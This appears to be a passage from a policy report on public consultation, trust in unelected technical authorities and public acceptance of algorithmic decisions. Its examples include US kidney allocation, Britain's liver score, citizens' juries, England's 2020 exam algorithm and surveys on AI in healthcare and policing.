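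The committee changed a rule on consent after hospitals objected to asking every patient to state the lowest quality of kidney they would accept. The final policy required this only for the riskiest 15% of kidneys. But the committee refused requests to cap the credit for earlier dialysis, because a cap would have hurt minority patients most. Objections about age had shaped the design years earlier, while the main choice was still open, but by the time of the formal consultation people could mostly change only details.

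### What happened after 2014

Stewart, Beck and Kucheryavaya (2016), in *The New Kidney Allocation System (KAS)*, compared the first year under the new rules with the year before.

| | Year before | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20% of kidneys that went to people aged 50 and over | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| All transplants that went to people aged 50 and over | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Transplants that went to the patients who were hardest to match | 2.5% | 13.0% |
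| Kidneys that hospitals discarded | 18.5% | 19.3% |

The overall share for older patients was close to the simulated 52%. Discards rose, which was disappointing because one of the aims had been to make better use of kidneys. But HealthDay's *Kidney Allocation System Cuts Racial Disparities in Transplant* reports that Melanson and colleagues found the gaps in monthly transplant rates between White patients and Black or Hispanic patients shrank until they were no longer statistically significant.

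Participants in the long debate had largely overlooked geography. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local area, and waiting times varied enormously between areas. In Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), Robinson observes that arguments about equity drew attention away from these boundaries. A 2017 lawsuit drew attention back to them. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, objected that one from just across the border in New Jersey would go to a less sick patient there. OPTN (2019) then conceded that it could not justify such boundaries for kidneys under federal rules. OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region in Kidney Allocation Policy* (2019) proposed replacing them with a circle around the donor's hospital with a radius of 500 nautical miles. After public comment, OPTN reduced the radius to 250 nautical miles, and the change took effect in 2021.

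The network also corrected an error in the data used in the formula. Laboratories had used a race adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay the date their waiting time began to count. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then made hospitals correct the dates. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had gained waiting time. In 2013 the committee had refused to use kidney function tests to backdate waiting time, partly because no central database held the results.

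A fair formula helps only if people follow it. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the organisations that place organs had skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly a fifth of transplants in 2024.

### Britain's liver score

Since 2018 the British health service has offered most livers from brain-dead donors according to the Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years.

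Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and eight with it. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 38 years and the older one seven. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains three years and the older one four, so the older patient comes first. This simplifies the real score, which averages over many possible outcomes, but it shows how the five-year limit can change who comes first.

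In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in The Lancet Healthy Longevity also found that the score disadvantaged younger adults. The health service replied that fewer people had died on the waiting list since the change. Both may be right, because a score that prioritises people at the greatest immediate risk can prevent deaths on the list and still result in many years of life being lost later.

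Statisticians can defend the limit because predictions are less reliable further ahead, but it also determines whose future years count. The American committee faced that question before it chose a formula, whereas in Britain the dispute became prominent only after hospitals had used the score for years.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

Patients on a waiting list have a personal interest in the rule, but some public bodies have consulted people who have no such interest. In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service in England should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council considered moral questions and left decisions about individual drugs to NICE's expert committees.

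The council advised that age should matter only where it affects a treatment's benefits or risks for the patient, and NICE put this into its guidelines. Most members also supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would spend unusually large sums on people in immediate danger of death, but NICE rejected this because the money would have to come from other patients. NICE stopped convening the council in the mid-2010s and later moved to NICE Listens, which recruits new participants for each topic. This is more flexible and avoids the expense of a permanent council, but participants have less time to gain experience.

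Two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, considered AI in 2019. Each had 18 members and met for five days. They had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could explain their results in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and deciding which offenders to send to rehabilitation instead of court. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much, partly because an explanation can reveal bias and help someone do better next time. The data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, used their conclusions in non-binding guidance that advises organisations to suit explanations to the context.

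Several such exercises in Britain have focused on the police. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, brought together 50 people for 60 hours of workshops on facial recognition and similar technologies. The participants called for stronger legislation and an independent oversight body. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes a separate dialogue in which 58 people welcomed AI's speed but expected officers to check its output before making a decision. The 36 Londoners in the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) also gave conditional support.

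The Home Office then held its own dialogue on facial recognition with under-represented groups. In November 2026 the department said its consultation and engagement had shown public support for a specific law, and acknowledged "differing views" on what it should contain. The planned law and watchdog resemble what the Ada Lovelace Institute's participants had asked for. But a court, parliamentary committees and former commissioners had also pressed for better rules, so nobody can attribute the change to the participants.

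### Public input to AI companies' rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles and found it less biased than a comparison model and about as capable. The company kept its own principles, but in 2024 it added one from the project about respecting disability rights.

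OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge sample answers, then compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec. It adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. OpenAI rejected a change that would have let models tailor political content to particular groups because it considered this too easy to abuse.

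OpenAI may well have been right to refuse, but it alone had the power to decide. These exercises influenced some of the wording, but neither company had promised to accept the results, and participants could not appeal. The exercises also concerned the general behaviour of models, not the thresholds that insurers set.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Participation takes time, and the delay can do harm. The kidney review began in 2003 and the new system in 2014. The committee estimated that the new rules would save over 8,000 years of life annually, so each year of delay was a serious loss. But consultation caused only part of the delay. The committee began considering age matching in 2009 and learned of the legal problem in 2011, and earlier legal advice might have saved much of those two years. Participation can also be much faster, since a five-day jury would suit a narrow question such as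 how many wrongful flags an insurer should accept.

The people who take part may not resemble those affected. More than 92,000 people were waiting for a kidney in 2012, and the proposal drew only 225 responses through the website. Organisers can recruit a panel to reflect the population instead of waiting for volunteers, but a panel of 50 will contain few members of any small minority. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* describes one remedy: extra workshops with people from minority ethnic backgrounds, disabled people and LGBTQI people.

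Organised groups can also dominate an open consultation. The Polycystic Kidney Disease Foundation commented on the kidney proposal, and Liberty advised its supporters on how to answer the Home Office's questions about facial recognition. But hospitals, insurers and police forces are organised too, and officials would hear mostly from them if groups like Liberty and the kidney foundation didn't take part. The foundation also raised a fact about its members' health that the committee could check. Officials can reduce the risk of one group dominating by judging the reasons people give instead of counting responses.

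The most damaging complaint about consultation is that it changes nothing and makes a finished decision look democratic. Computer Weekly reported that Liberty asked the government to stop expanding police facial recognition while it consulted. If the expansion continues, some answers will be harder to act on because forces will already have bought the equipment. A public body can answer the complaint only by showing what it changed and explaining why it refused other changes. The kidney committee did this for most of the objections it received, and American agencies must do it for significant comments on binding rules.

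### When participation changed a rule

People had the most influence when they took part before the rule-maker had settled on a design. Older patients' concerns helped to defeat the life-years ranking, but similar objections in 2012 did not change the survival score. The committee could also act more easily on a specific alternative whose effects somebody could estimate, such as a smaller circle around the donor's hospital or a narrower consent rule, than on a general request for fairness.

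The larger changes usually needed outside pressure as well. The Age Discrimination Act ended age matching, and litigation helped end the fixed boundaries. Rule-makers that faced no such pressure, such as NICE and the AI companies, accepted the advice they agreed with.

Private insurers need not consult patients and face the least pressure to do so. An insurer could still show a panel of policyholders the errors at each threshold, much as the kidney committee compared its five options, and ask how many necessary treatments the insurer should be willing to delay. The insurer would have to follow the panel's answer only if a regulator or a contract required it.

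## How does trust in unelected technical authorities arise?

Most people will never sit on a kidney committee or a citizens' jury, and must decide whether to accept rules from regulators, statisticians and software companies whose work they cannot check. Researchers have attributed this acceptance to fair treatment, reputation, reliance on numbers, the ability to keep promises and dislike of politicians. The evidence for these explanations varies a good deal, and not all of them apply to a company that sells software.

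### Fair treatment

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey authorities they consider legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy largely by whether the procedures are fair. His study surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Respondents cared less about winning than about whether officials were neutral and honest, let them state their views, and treated them with respect.

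The second round let Tyler see whether people's views changed after they dealt with the police or a court. But Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, noted that only 291 people in that round had something at stake in such a contact, and that other causal models might fit the data equally well. Hamilton also doubted that fair procedures would satisfy citizens who were short of food.

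The causation could run the other way, since people who already trust an institution may judge its procedures favorably. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* describes a dispute over this question about the US Supreme Court, another unelected body. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski argued that fair procedures indirectly made people more willing to accept unpopular rulings. James Gibson questioned the direction of causation between beliefs in their account.

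Experiments can separate the two, and their results are mixed. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports an Australian trial in which police added a scripted conversation to roadside breath tests that normally took about 20 seconds. The script included how many people die on the roads, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (2015) reports an attempt to repeat this in Scotland with a checklist and a leaflet. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them fell, and their general view of the police did not change.

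Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, ran a more ambitious trial on 120 high-crime streets in three American cities. On half the streets, the patrol officers had received 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Observers rode along with both groups of officers without knowing which had been trained. Trained officers listened more, showed less disrespect and made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime during the trial was 14% lower on their streets than on the others. Residents of their streets were also less likely to report police harassment, but their belief in the legitimacy of the police barely differed from that of residents on the other streets. One possible reason is that untrained officers still did roughly 40% to 50% of the policing on the streets assigned to trained officers.

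*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies that found a similar pattern. Training in fair treatment improved people's satisfaction and cooperation but had no clear effect on legitimacy. But only seven evaluations measured legitimacy, and their combined result leaned towards an improvement, so the training may increase legitimacy.

Studies that compare fair treatment with plainly unfair treatment get stronger results. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people saw the police treat someone fairly or unfairly, and trust averaged 3.70 after fair treatment and 3.01 after unfair treatment. Posch's doctoral thesis, which used the Scottish trial and several online experiments, also found that fair procedure plays a central role. These findings may be compatible with the field trials, which compared extra courtesy with ordinary policing, because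 unfairness may reduce trust more easily than extra courtesy increases it.

An insurer that refuses to cover treatment without giving reasons or letting the patient speak to anyone fails Tyler's test, even if the refusal is medically correct. It should explain its decisions and hear from patients whether or not that increases trust. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) similarly remain sceptical that fair treatment by police reduces crime, but think it has social value of its own.

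### A reputation with several audiences

Most people have never dealt with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, so their trust in it cannot come from how it has treated them. In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) attributes much of the agency's power to a reputation that "inspires praise and fear". No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA declares it safe and effective. The agency has fewer resources than most agencies, yet it influences medical research worldwide, and regulators in dozens of countries model themselves on it.

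*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as the beliefs that multiple audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. These audiences look for different things, so scientists may care whether the FDA's methods are sound, while drug companies may care whether it will block their next product. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the general public believes the agency has kept people safe and generally "gets it right".

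Thalidomide, a sedative, did much to create that belief. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking its manufacturer for better safety evidence, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more power by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work.

Carpenter's evidence is mainly historical. It shows in detail how one agency's reputation and power grew together, but one agency's history cannot establish how much each contributed to the other.

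Reputation can also distort how officials weigh different kinds of error. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors can often identify the victims, but if it delays a good one, nobody may know which patients would have lived. An agency that protects its reputation therefore has a reason to be too cautious. Police forces that use facial recognition may have the opposite incentive, because an arrest makes the news and the questioning of an innocent person usually does not.

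### Numbers in place of judgement

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt strict calculation because outsiders distrust their judgement. Professions with enough standing could resist the pressure to do so. In 1853, for example, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace their assessment of whether an insurer was sound.

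The US Army Corps of Engineers estimated whether the benefits of dams and waterways would exceed their costs. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the twentieth century most people accepted these estimates on the Corps's authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railways began to challenge the estimates, and the Corps came into conflict with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation. After the agencies tried and failed to negotiate a common method, they had to justify their calculations by general economic principles.

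In an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter said that experts often disliked such inflexible rules but felt they had no choice. He also sees value in the rules because they make it harder for anyone to get special treatment, while a welfare official with complete discretion may favour people who seem familiar.

Porter's account fits Arkansas closely because the state needed a formula for home care after federal officials ruled out nurses' discretion. It fits EviCore less well because insurers hire the company mainly to control spending.

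A calculation gives outsiders a reason for trust only if they can examine it. A patient cannot dispute a secret score the way the railways could dispute the Corps' assumptions about a canal. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts America's open, quantitative and adversarial regulation with Britain's closed and informal style. It blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected herds. Many scoring products combine American reliance on numbers with British secrecy.

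### Promises that politicians might break

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that governments give power to independent bodies mainly to make their promises credible. The need for expertise would not by itself require giving up the decision, because politicians could take expert advice and still decide for themselves. Promises are hard to believe when, for example, a company builds a power station. It cannot move the station afterwards, so politicians who want votes may force electricity prices below its costs. A company that expects this will not build. If an independent regulator sets the prices, the government's promise of fair treatment is easier to believe.

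Majone wants regulators to give reasons for their decisions, and thinks elected politicians should settle conflicts between values. In his view, politicians may overrule a regulator, but they should have to do it openly and accept some political damage. In Germany, for example, the economics minister can allow a merger that the competition authority has blocked, but must first get the opinion of another independent body. Ministers have rarely allowed such mergers.

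Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, develops this argument in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he writes that the public does not want independent agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions for giving an agency power insulated from daily politics. The table applies five of them to a central bank, his main example, and to a vendor that scores requests for medical treatment.

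| Tucker's condition | Central bank | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Low inflation, often with a numerical target | "Reasonable and necessary" care, on which experts can disagree |
| A settled policy needs a credible commitment | Politicians may want low interest rates before an election | Coverage rules need protection from pressure, but the vendor can move its own threshold |
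| The body makes no big choices about distribution or values | Mostly, although some of its tools affect who gains | The threshold divides the cost of errors between patients and insurers |
| The legislature can oversee the work | It can compare published inflation with the target | It usually cannot see the threshold |
| Public esteem ties decision-makers to the goal | Central bankers want to be known for stable prices | Managers want a good name with insurers |

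British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold and then gave in to complaints, which shows how a promise can fail without an independent body. Under Tucker's scheme, Parliament would decide how many false matches were acceptable, and an independent regulator would keep the threshold at a level that met that limit. The regulator could change the threshold when police bought new software, but could not relax the limit.

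Majone and Tucker are better at explaining when independent power is justified than why people trust it. Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* describes critics who say that unelected bodies promote technocracy at the expense of democracy, and some who say that they strengthen populists. An agency can therefore be well justified and still provoke resentment, especially if voters no longer share the goal that an earlier legislature gave it.

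### Do citizens prefer experts to politicians?

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse suggested in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans would be content to leave decisions to others. Drawing on focus groups and a 1998 national survey, they argued that people dislike political conflict, have little wish to take part and suspect politicians of serving themselves. These people want government by decision-makers who have nothing to gain, with democratic controls available if something goes wrong.

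In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action. Only 31% thought government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions, and 32% said the same of successful business people. The figures show widespread impatience with politicians but much less support for replacing them.

Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in *Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?* (2010) by pairing the original survey statements with others that favoured debate and compromise. Many people agreed with both. The researchers also invited citizens to online discussions with their members of Congress. People frustrated with ordinary politics were often more willing to take part, which suggests they had withdrawn from it because they thought nobody would listen.

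Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe citizens who will accept experts because the experts are disinterested. Even if this thesis is correct, most vendors have little reason to expect such acceptance. A WISeR vendor that earns money when Medicare refuses a claim is not disinterested.

### Is more trust the right aim?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* and later work that people should trust those who deserve it and distrust those who do not. She thinks that much of the discussion about restoring trust has the wrong goal. To judge who deserves trust, people need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. General polls of trust do not measure such specific judgements, and people who tell a pollster that they distrust an institution may still rely on it every day.

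O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information is enough, because few people can assess it. She prefers "intelligent accountability", in which independent experts with enough time to judge an institution's work report their findings in terms others can use. For example, an insurer might have an outside doctor check a random sample of refusals and publish how many were wrong. A patient could learn more from that figure than from the model's source code.

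Her argument shows a danger in research on fair treatment. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* points out that techniques for getting people to comply with the police need moral and legal scrutiny as well as empirical study. An insurer could teach its staff to listen sympathetically while leaving an indefensible threshold unchanged. If patients then trusted the insurer more and stopped appealing, their trust would leave them worse off.

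### Performance and recognised authority

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes how well an AI system performs from its perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people recognise the authority behind it. The main example is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

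Abiri proposes three principles for regulation: integration, familiarity and contestation. Integration means that institutions people already recognise, such as legislatures or regulators, adopt the important rules, so everyone can see who wrote them. Familiarity means publishing the rules and reasons in forms that people know and can learn to use, with a record of changes. Contestation guarantees a second look by an impartial reviewer who has access to the evidence, works to a deadline and can correct both the decision and the rule.

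He accepts that companies can make their own procedures fairer. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasoning. But a company cannot give itself public authority by imitating a court. Fair procedures may justify how Meta removes a post without showing why Meta should make the rules.

Some of Abiri's evidence raises a problem for his proposal. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that just putting a policy into legal form made Chinese respondents see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Fair treatment had a larger effect. Regulators could therefore raise perceived legitimacy with orderly documents that restrain nobody. Abiri warns against this and says the second look must be able to change results.

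### How England's exam algorithm lost public trust

England's exam results in 2020 show what can happen when an authority meets only part of this standard. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel school exams, and ministers asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers' estimates were likely to be generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model, much as Porter would expect when officials distrust professional judgement.

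Schools sent Ofqual a proposed grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the model used the ranking but not the proposed grades. It took the school's recent results, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and awarded grades in rank order. If the adjusted results allowed two A grades in a class of 20, the pupil ranked third could not get an A, however good their work was. Pupils in very small classes received the grades their teachers proposed, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

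On August 13, students learned that the model had lowered about 39% of the A-level grades their teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let students have the teacher's grade whenever it was higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model was designed to meet the aim that ministers had set.

People knew who had set the rules. Ofqual is a public regulator, and it had received more than 12,000 responses to a consultation. But its reasons were unfamiliar to students, who expect a grade to reflect their own work. Ofqual could not explain to a pupil why she had lost a university place by citing a national goal of stable results. The appeals process was also weak. Pupils could not challenge their teacher's ranking on academic grounds, and the government changed the appeal rules two days before the results. Expert scrutiny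 was limited too. The Royal Statistical Society offered two specialists to help, but they would not accept Ofqual's confidentiality terms.

The reversal sharply increased the share of top grades, and universities had to find room for more students. Even so, many people preferred teachers' generous grades to those of a model that sacrificed individual accuracy to keep the pattern of national results stable.

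ITPro's *Half of UK adults don’t trust computer algorithms* reports a survey carried out afterwards by BCS, a professional body for computing. It found that 53% of adults did not trust algorithms to make decisions about them, and only 7% trusted their use in education. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show how much of this distrust the exam results caused.

### Confidence in American health information

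Agencies can also quickly lose trust that they spent decades earning. The American polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of adults with high trust in federal information about healthcare fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in summer 2026. The poll covered 1,036 people and had a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point fall.

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026) report in *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* that Republicans became more suspicious and Democrats less suspicious when Joe Biden was president. Vaccines are an exception to the current divide, since about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents have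 little or no trust in federal information about them.

Some of this distrust may be justified. Thousands of federal employees have left or lost their jobs, experts have warned about the quality of government data, and new vaccination advice conflicts with that of medical organisations. But the same changes cannot have made federal information both better and worse, so people's views of the president probably explain much of the partisan shift in trust.

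These results complicate Carpenter's account, because a reputation for science may not protect an agency once people associate it with a party. They also give some support to Tucker's case for insulating agencies from political control, since the control that makes CMS answerable to voters also exposes it to partisan distrust. But the poll asked about information, and people who distrust an agency's information may still follow its rules or take the medicines it has approved.

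### Can a software vendor earn the same trust?

Vendors and expert agencies both know more than the people who rely on them, and both can lose business or influence if they make serious mistakes. But a hospital can compare competing products and refuse to renew a contract, whereas a drug company that wants to sell in the United States has no alternative to the FDA. For the buyer, competition may therefore impose a discipline on vendors that agencies don't face.

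From the patient's side, EviCore resembles the FDA less. The FDA restrains companies on the public's behalf, while EviCore restrains patients on behalf of insurers, its most important audience. Similarly, the most important audience for a company that sells face-matching software is the police, not the people the software wrongly flags.

Some mistakes are also harder for the public to discover than others. Doctors report the side effects of medicines, and researchers can study them. But a patient whom Optum's software ranked too low had nothing to report, so a vendor can keep a good reputation it does not deserve.

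A vendor also cannot easily make the kind of promise Majone describes. A legislature can protect a regulator's independence by statute, but nothing comparable protected Axon's promise about facial recognition. A contract can bind a vendor more firmly, but usually only the buyer can enforce it.

People can rely on a regulator that has examined the software instead of on the vendor. The FDA does this for some medical AI and has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use it, many of them for reading scans. Patients do not need to know who made the software, just as they do not need to know who made a pill. The software that insurers use to review treatment requests, or that police use to match faces, does not need a federal agency's approval before use.

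## How far does the public accept AI decisions, and what changes that?

Most Americans have used AI, but few would let it make major decisions about people on its own. By the summer of 2026, 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool. But according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on parole or on who gets priority for a medical procedure. Answers about hiring, loans and college admission were similar. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should have no role at all.

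The survey ran online from July 5 to August 1 and covered 5,154 adults. They were not a random sample, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, as long as it did not make the final decision. Courts that use risk scores generally say they use them this way, so the 26% figure is more relevant to them.

### Healthcare, insurance and policing

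Many patients want to know when doctors use AI and to have some control over it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. In the survey, 53% said they had "not too much" or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. Some 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had. About eight in ten said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, and 56% said the same about AI that schedules appointments.

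Only 16% of respondents said that their providers had ever used AI, and 46% were not sure. Many patients therefore cannot object to a particular system, because they do not know whether they have encountered one. The questions were about doctors and other providers, and patients are even less likely to notice when an insurer uses software to review a treatment request.

Researchers have paid little attention to public opinion on AI in insurance. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI. Healthcare, security and public administration were each covered by more than 20, but insurance was not among the fields they counted. The closest evidence is Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026). It found that 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias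 or unfair treatment. When asked whether AI would increase or reduce bias, 39% said they were unsure, more than gave any other answer. About three-quarters strongly agreed that companies should tell them when AI is involved.

In a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 91% saw benefits in police use of facial recognition and 39% were concerned about it, which means many people held both views. Concern was higher among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%). A national average can therefore understate concern among the people most exposed to mistaken matches.

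### Whom do people want in charge of AI?

Most polls on this question cover AI in general, and respondents favour public authorities over companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19. In it, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Of the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public.

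Nearly nine in ten respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, but the question included no drawbacks, such as a delay before a useful medical system reaches hospitals. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

People can prefer the government to companies without trusting the government much. Few Americans had high trust in federal health information that same summer. Verasight's question also offered only two authorities, so it cannot show how many people would have preferred a court, a standards body or a panel of patients.

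Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Ipsos polling cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore. The report also cites a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, where a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

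Party loyalty affects some of these attitudes in the United States. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. The great improvement in AI systems over that period would not by itself explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. They still largely agreed on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting it to be strict.

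### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This widely repeated finding seems to contradict the reluctance to let AI make decisions. The organisation collected the data in online sessions with people in about 70 countries.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the same number a different meaning. It reports that 58% of participants in one round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This matches the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which describes a question about how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. The Index therefore probably presents a comparison between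 two percentages as a claim about what each person thinks.

Suppose that 58 of 100 people trust their chatbot and 28 trust their representatives. These figures show that more people trust chatbots than trust representatives, but not how many people trust their chatbot more than their representatives. The number who trust only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30, if all 28 also trust their chatbot, to 58, if none of them do. Some people may also trust both, but to different degrees.

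The figure also varies between rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds and finds that 50% of participants trusted their chatbot and 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The 38% is a large minority, but it does not support the organisation's statement that "the global public" consistently held this view. Each round had only around 1,000 participants, or about 15 per country, and people who join an online discussion may be more comfortable with chatbots than the general public.

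Even so, many people could trust a chatbot and still refuse to let AI decide on parole. Somebody who asks a chatbot for advice chooses the question, can ignore the answer and can stop using the product, while a prisoner can do none of these things with a parole system. Elected representatives are also easy to beat on trust. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, people trusted family doctors more than chatbots, and a doctor is usually the alternative to AI in healthcare.

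In the Index, 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. This gap matters for decisions about insurance or policing because a company often sets the criteria. Vendors have little reason to think that people who like their products would also accept their rules.

### Stakes, errors and human oversight

Surveys can record people's attitudes, but it is hard to tell from them why people hold those attitudes. Researchers therefore run survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different descriptions of a decision. If two groups read descriptions that differ in only one detail and then answer differently, that detail probably caused the difference.

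In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read one of three accounts of how the EU sets its yearly budget. In one, politicians decided; in another, an algorithm decided alone; and in the third, politicians voted on an algorithm's proposal. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending, but people who read that the algorithm had decided alone agreed less with the budget, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They also considered the process less fair and appropriate, by a similar amount.

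When politicians had the final vote, the algorithm's involvement made no significant difference to either rating. But it reduced people's sense that citizens could influence the process by 0.26 points. The reduction was 0.49 points when the algorithm decided alone. Citizens already felt they had little influence over EU politicians, who averaged 1.9 out of 5 on this measure.

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), tested more factors at once. Each of 599 Americans read 30 short descriptions of public decisions and rated how legitimate each decision was, from −100 to +100. About half read about decisions made by software and the rest about decisions made by people. The descriptions differed in the subject, the source of the data and the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10% to 50%. Those about software also differed in whether the organisation notified citizens,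 hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

| Decision made by software | Average rating | Gain from an overseer, compared with notice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | 1.9 | 2.3 (could easily be chance) |
| Where police patrol | −5.5 | 16.8 |
| Which schools get state funds | −7.8 | 8.7 |
| Which health services a patient gets | −11.3 | 12.7 |
| Who gets parole | −13.5 | 19.0 |

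People were least willing to accept software in the decisions that matter most to the person affected. Oversight helped most in policing, parole and healthcare. When there was an overseer, ratings no longer differed significantly according to what the decision was about.

Errors also had a large effect. Each ten-point rise in the error rate lowered the rating by 10.8 points for software and 14.8 points for human decision-makers. These participants forgave software's mistakes more easily than people's, contrary to the common claim.

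Adding an overseer raised the legitimacy rating by 11.1 points compared with notice alone, slightly more than cutting the error rate by ten points did. Software that was wrong 30% of the time but had an overseer therefore seemed about as legitimate as software that was wrong 20% of the time and had only a notice. People were not told that the overseer corrected anything. An agency could therefore win acceptance by hiring someone to watch a poor system instead of improving it, even though reviewers often miss software's errors.

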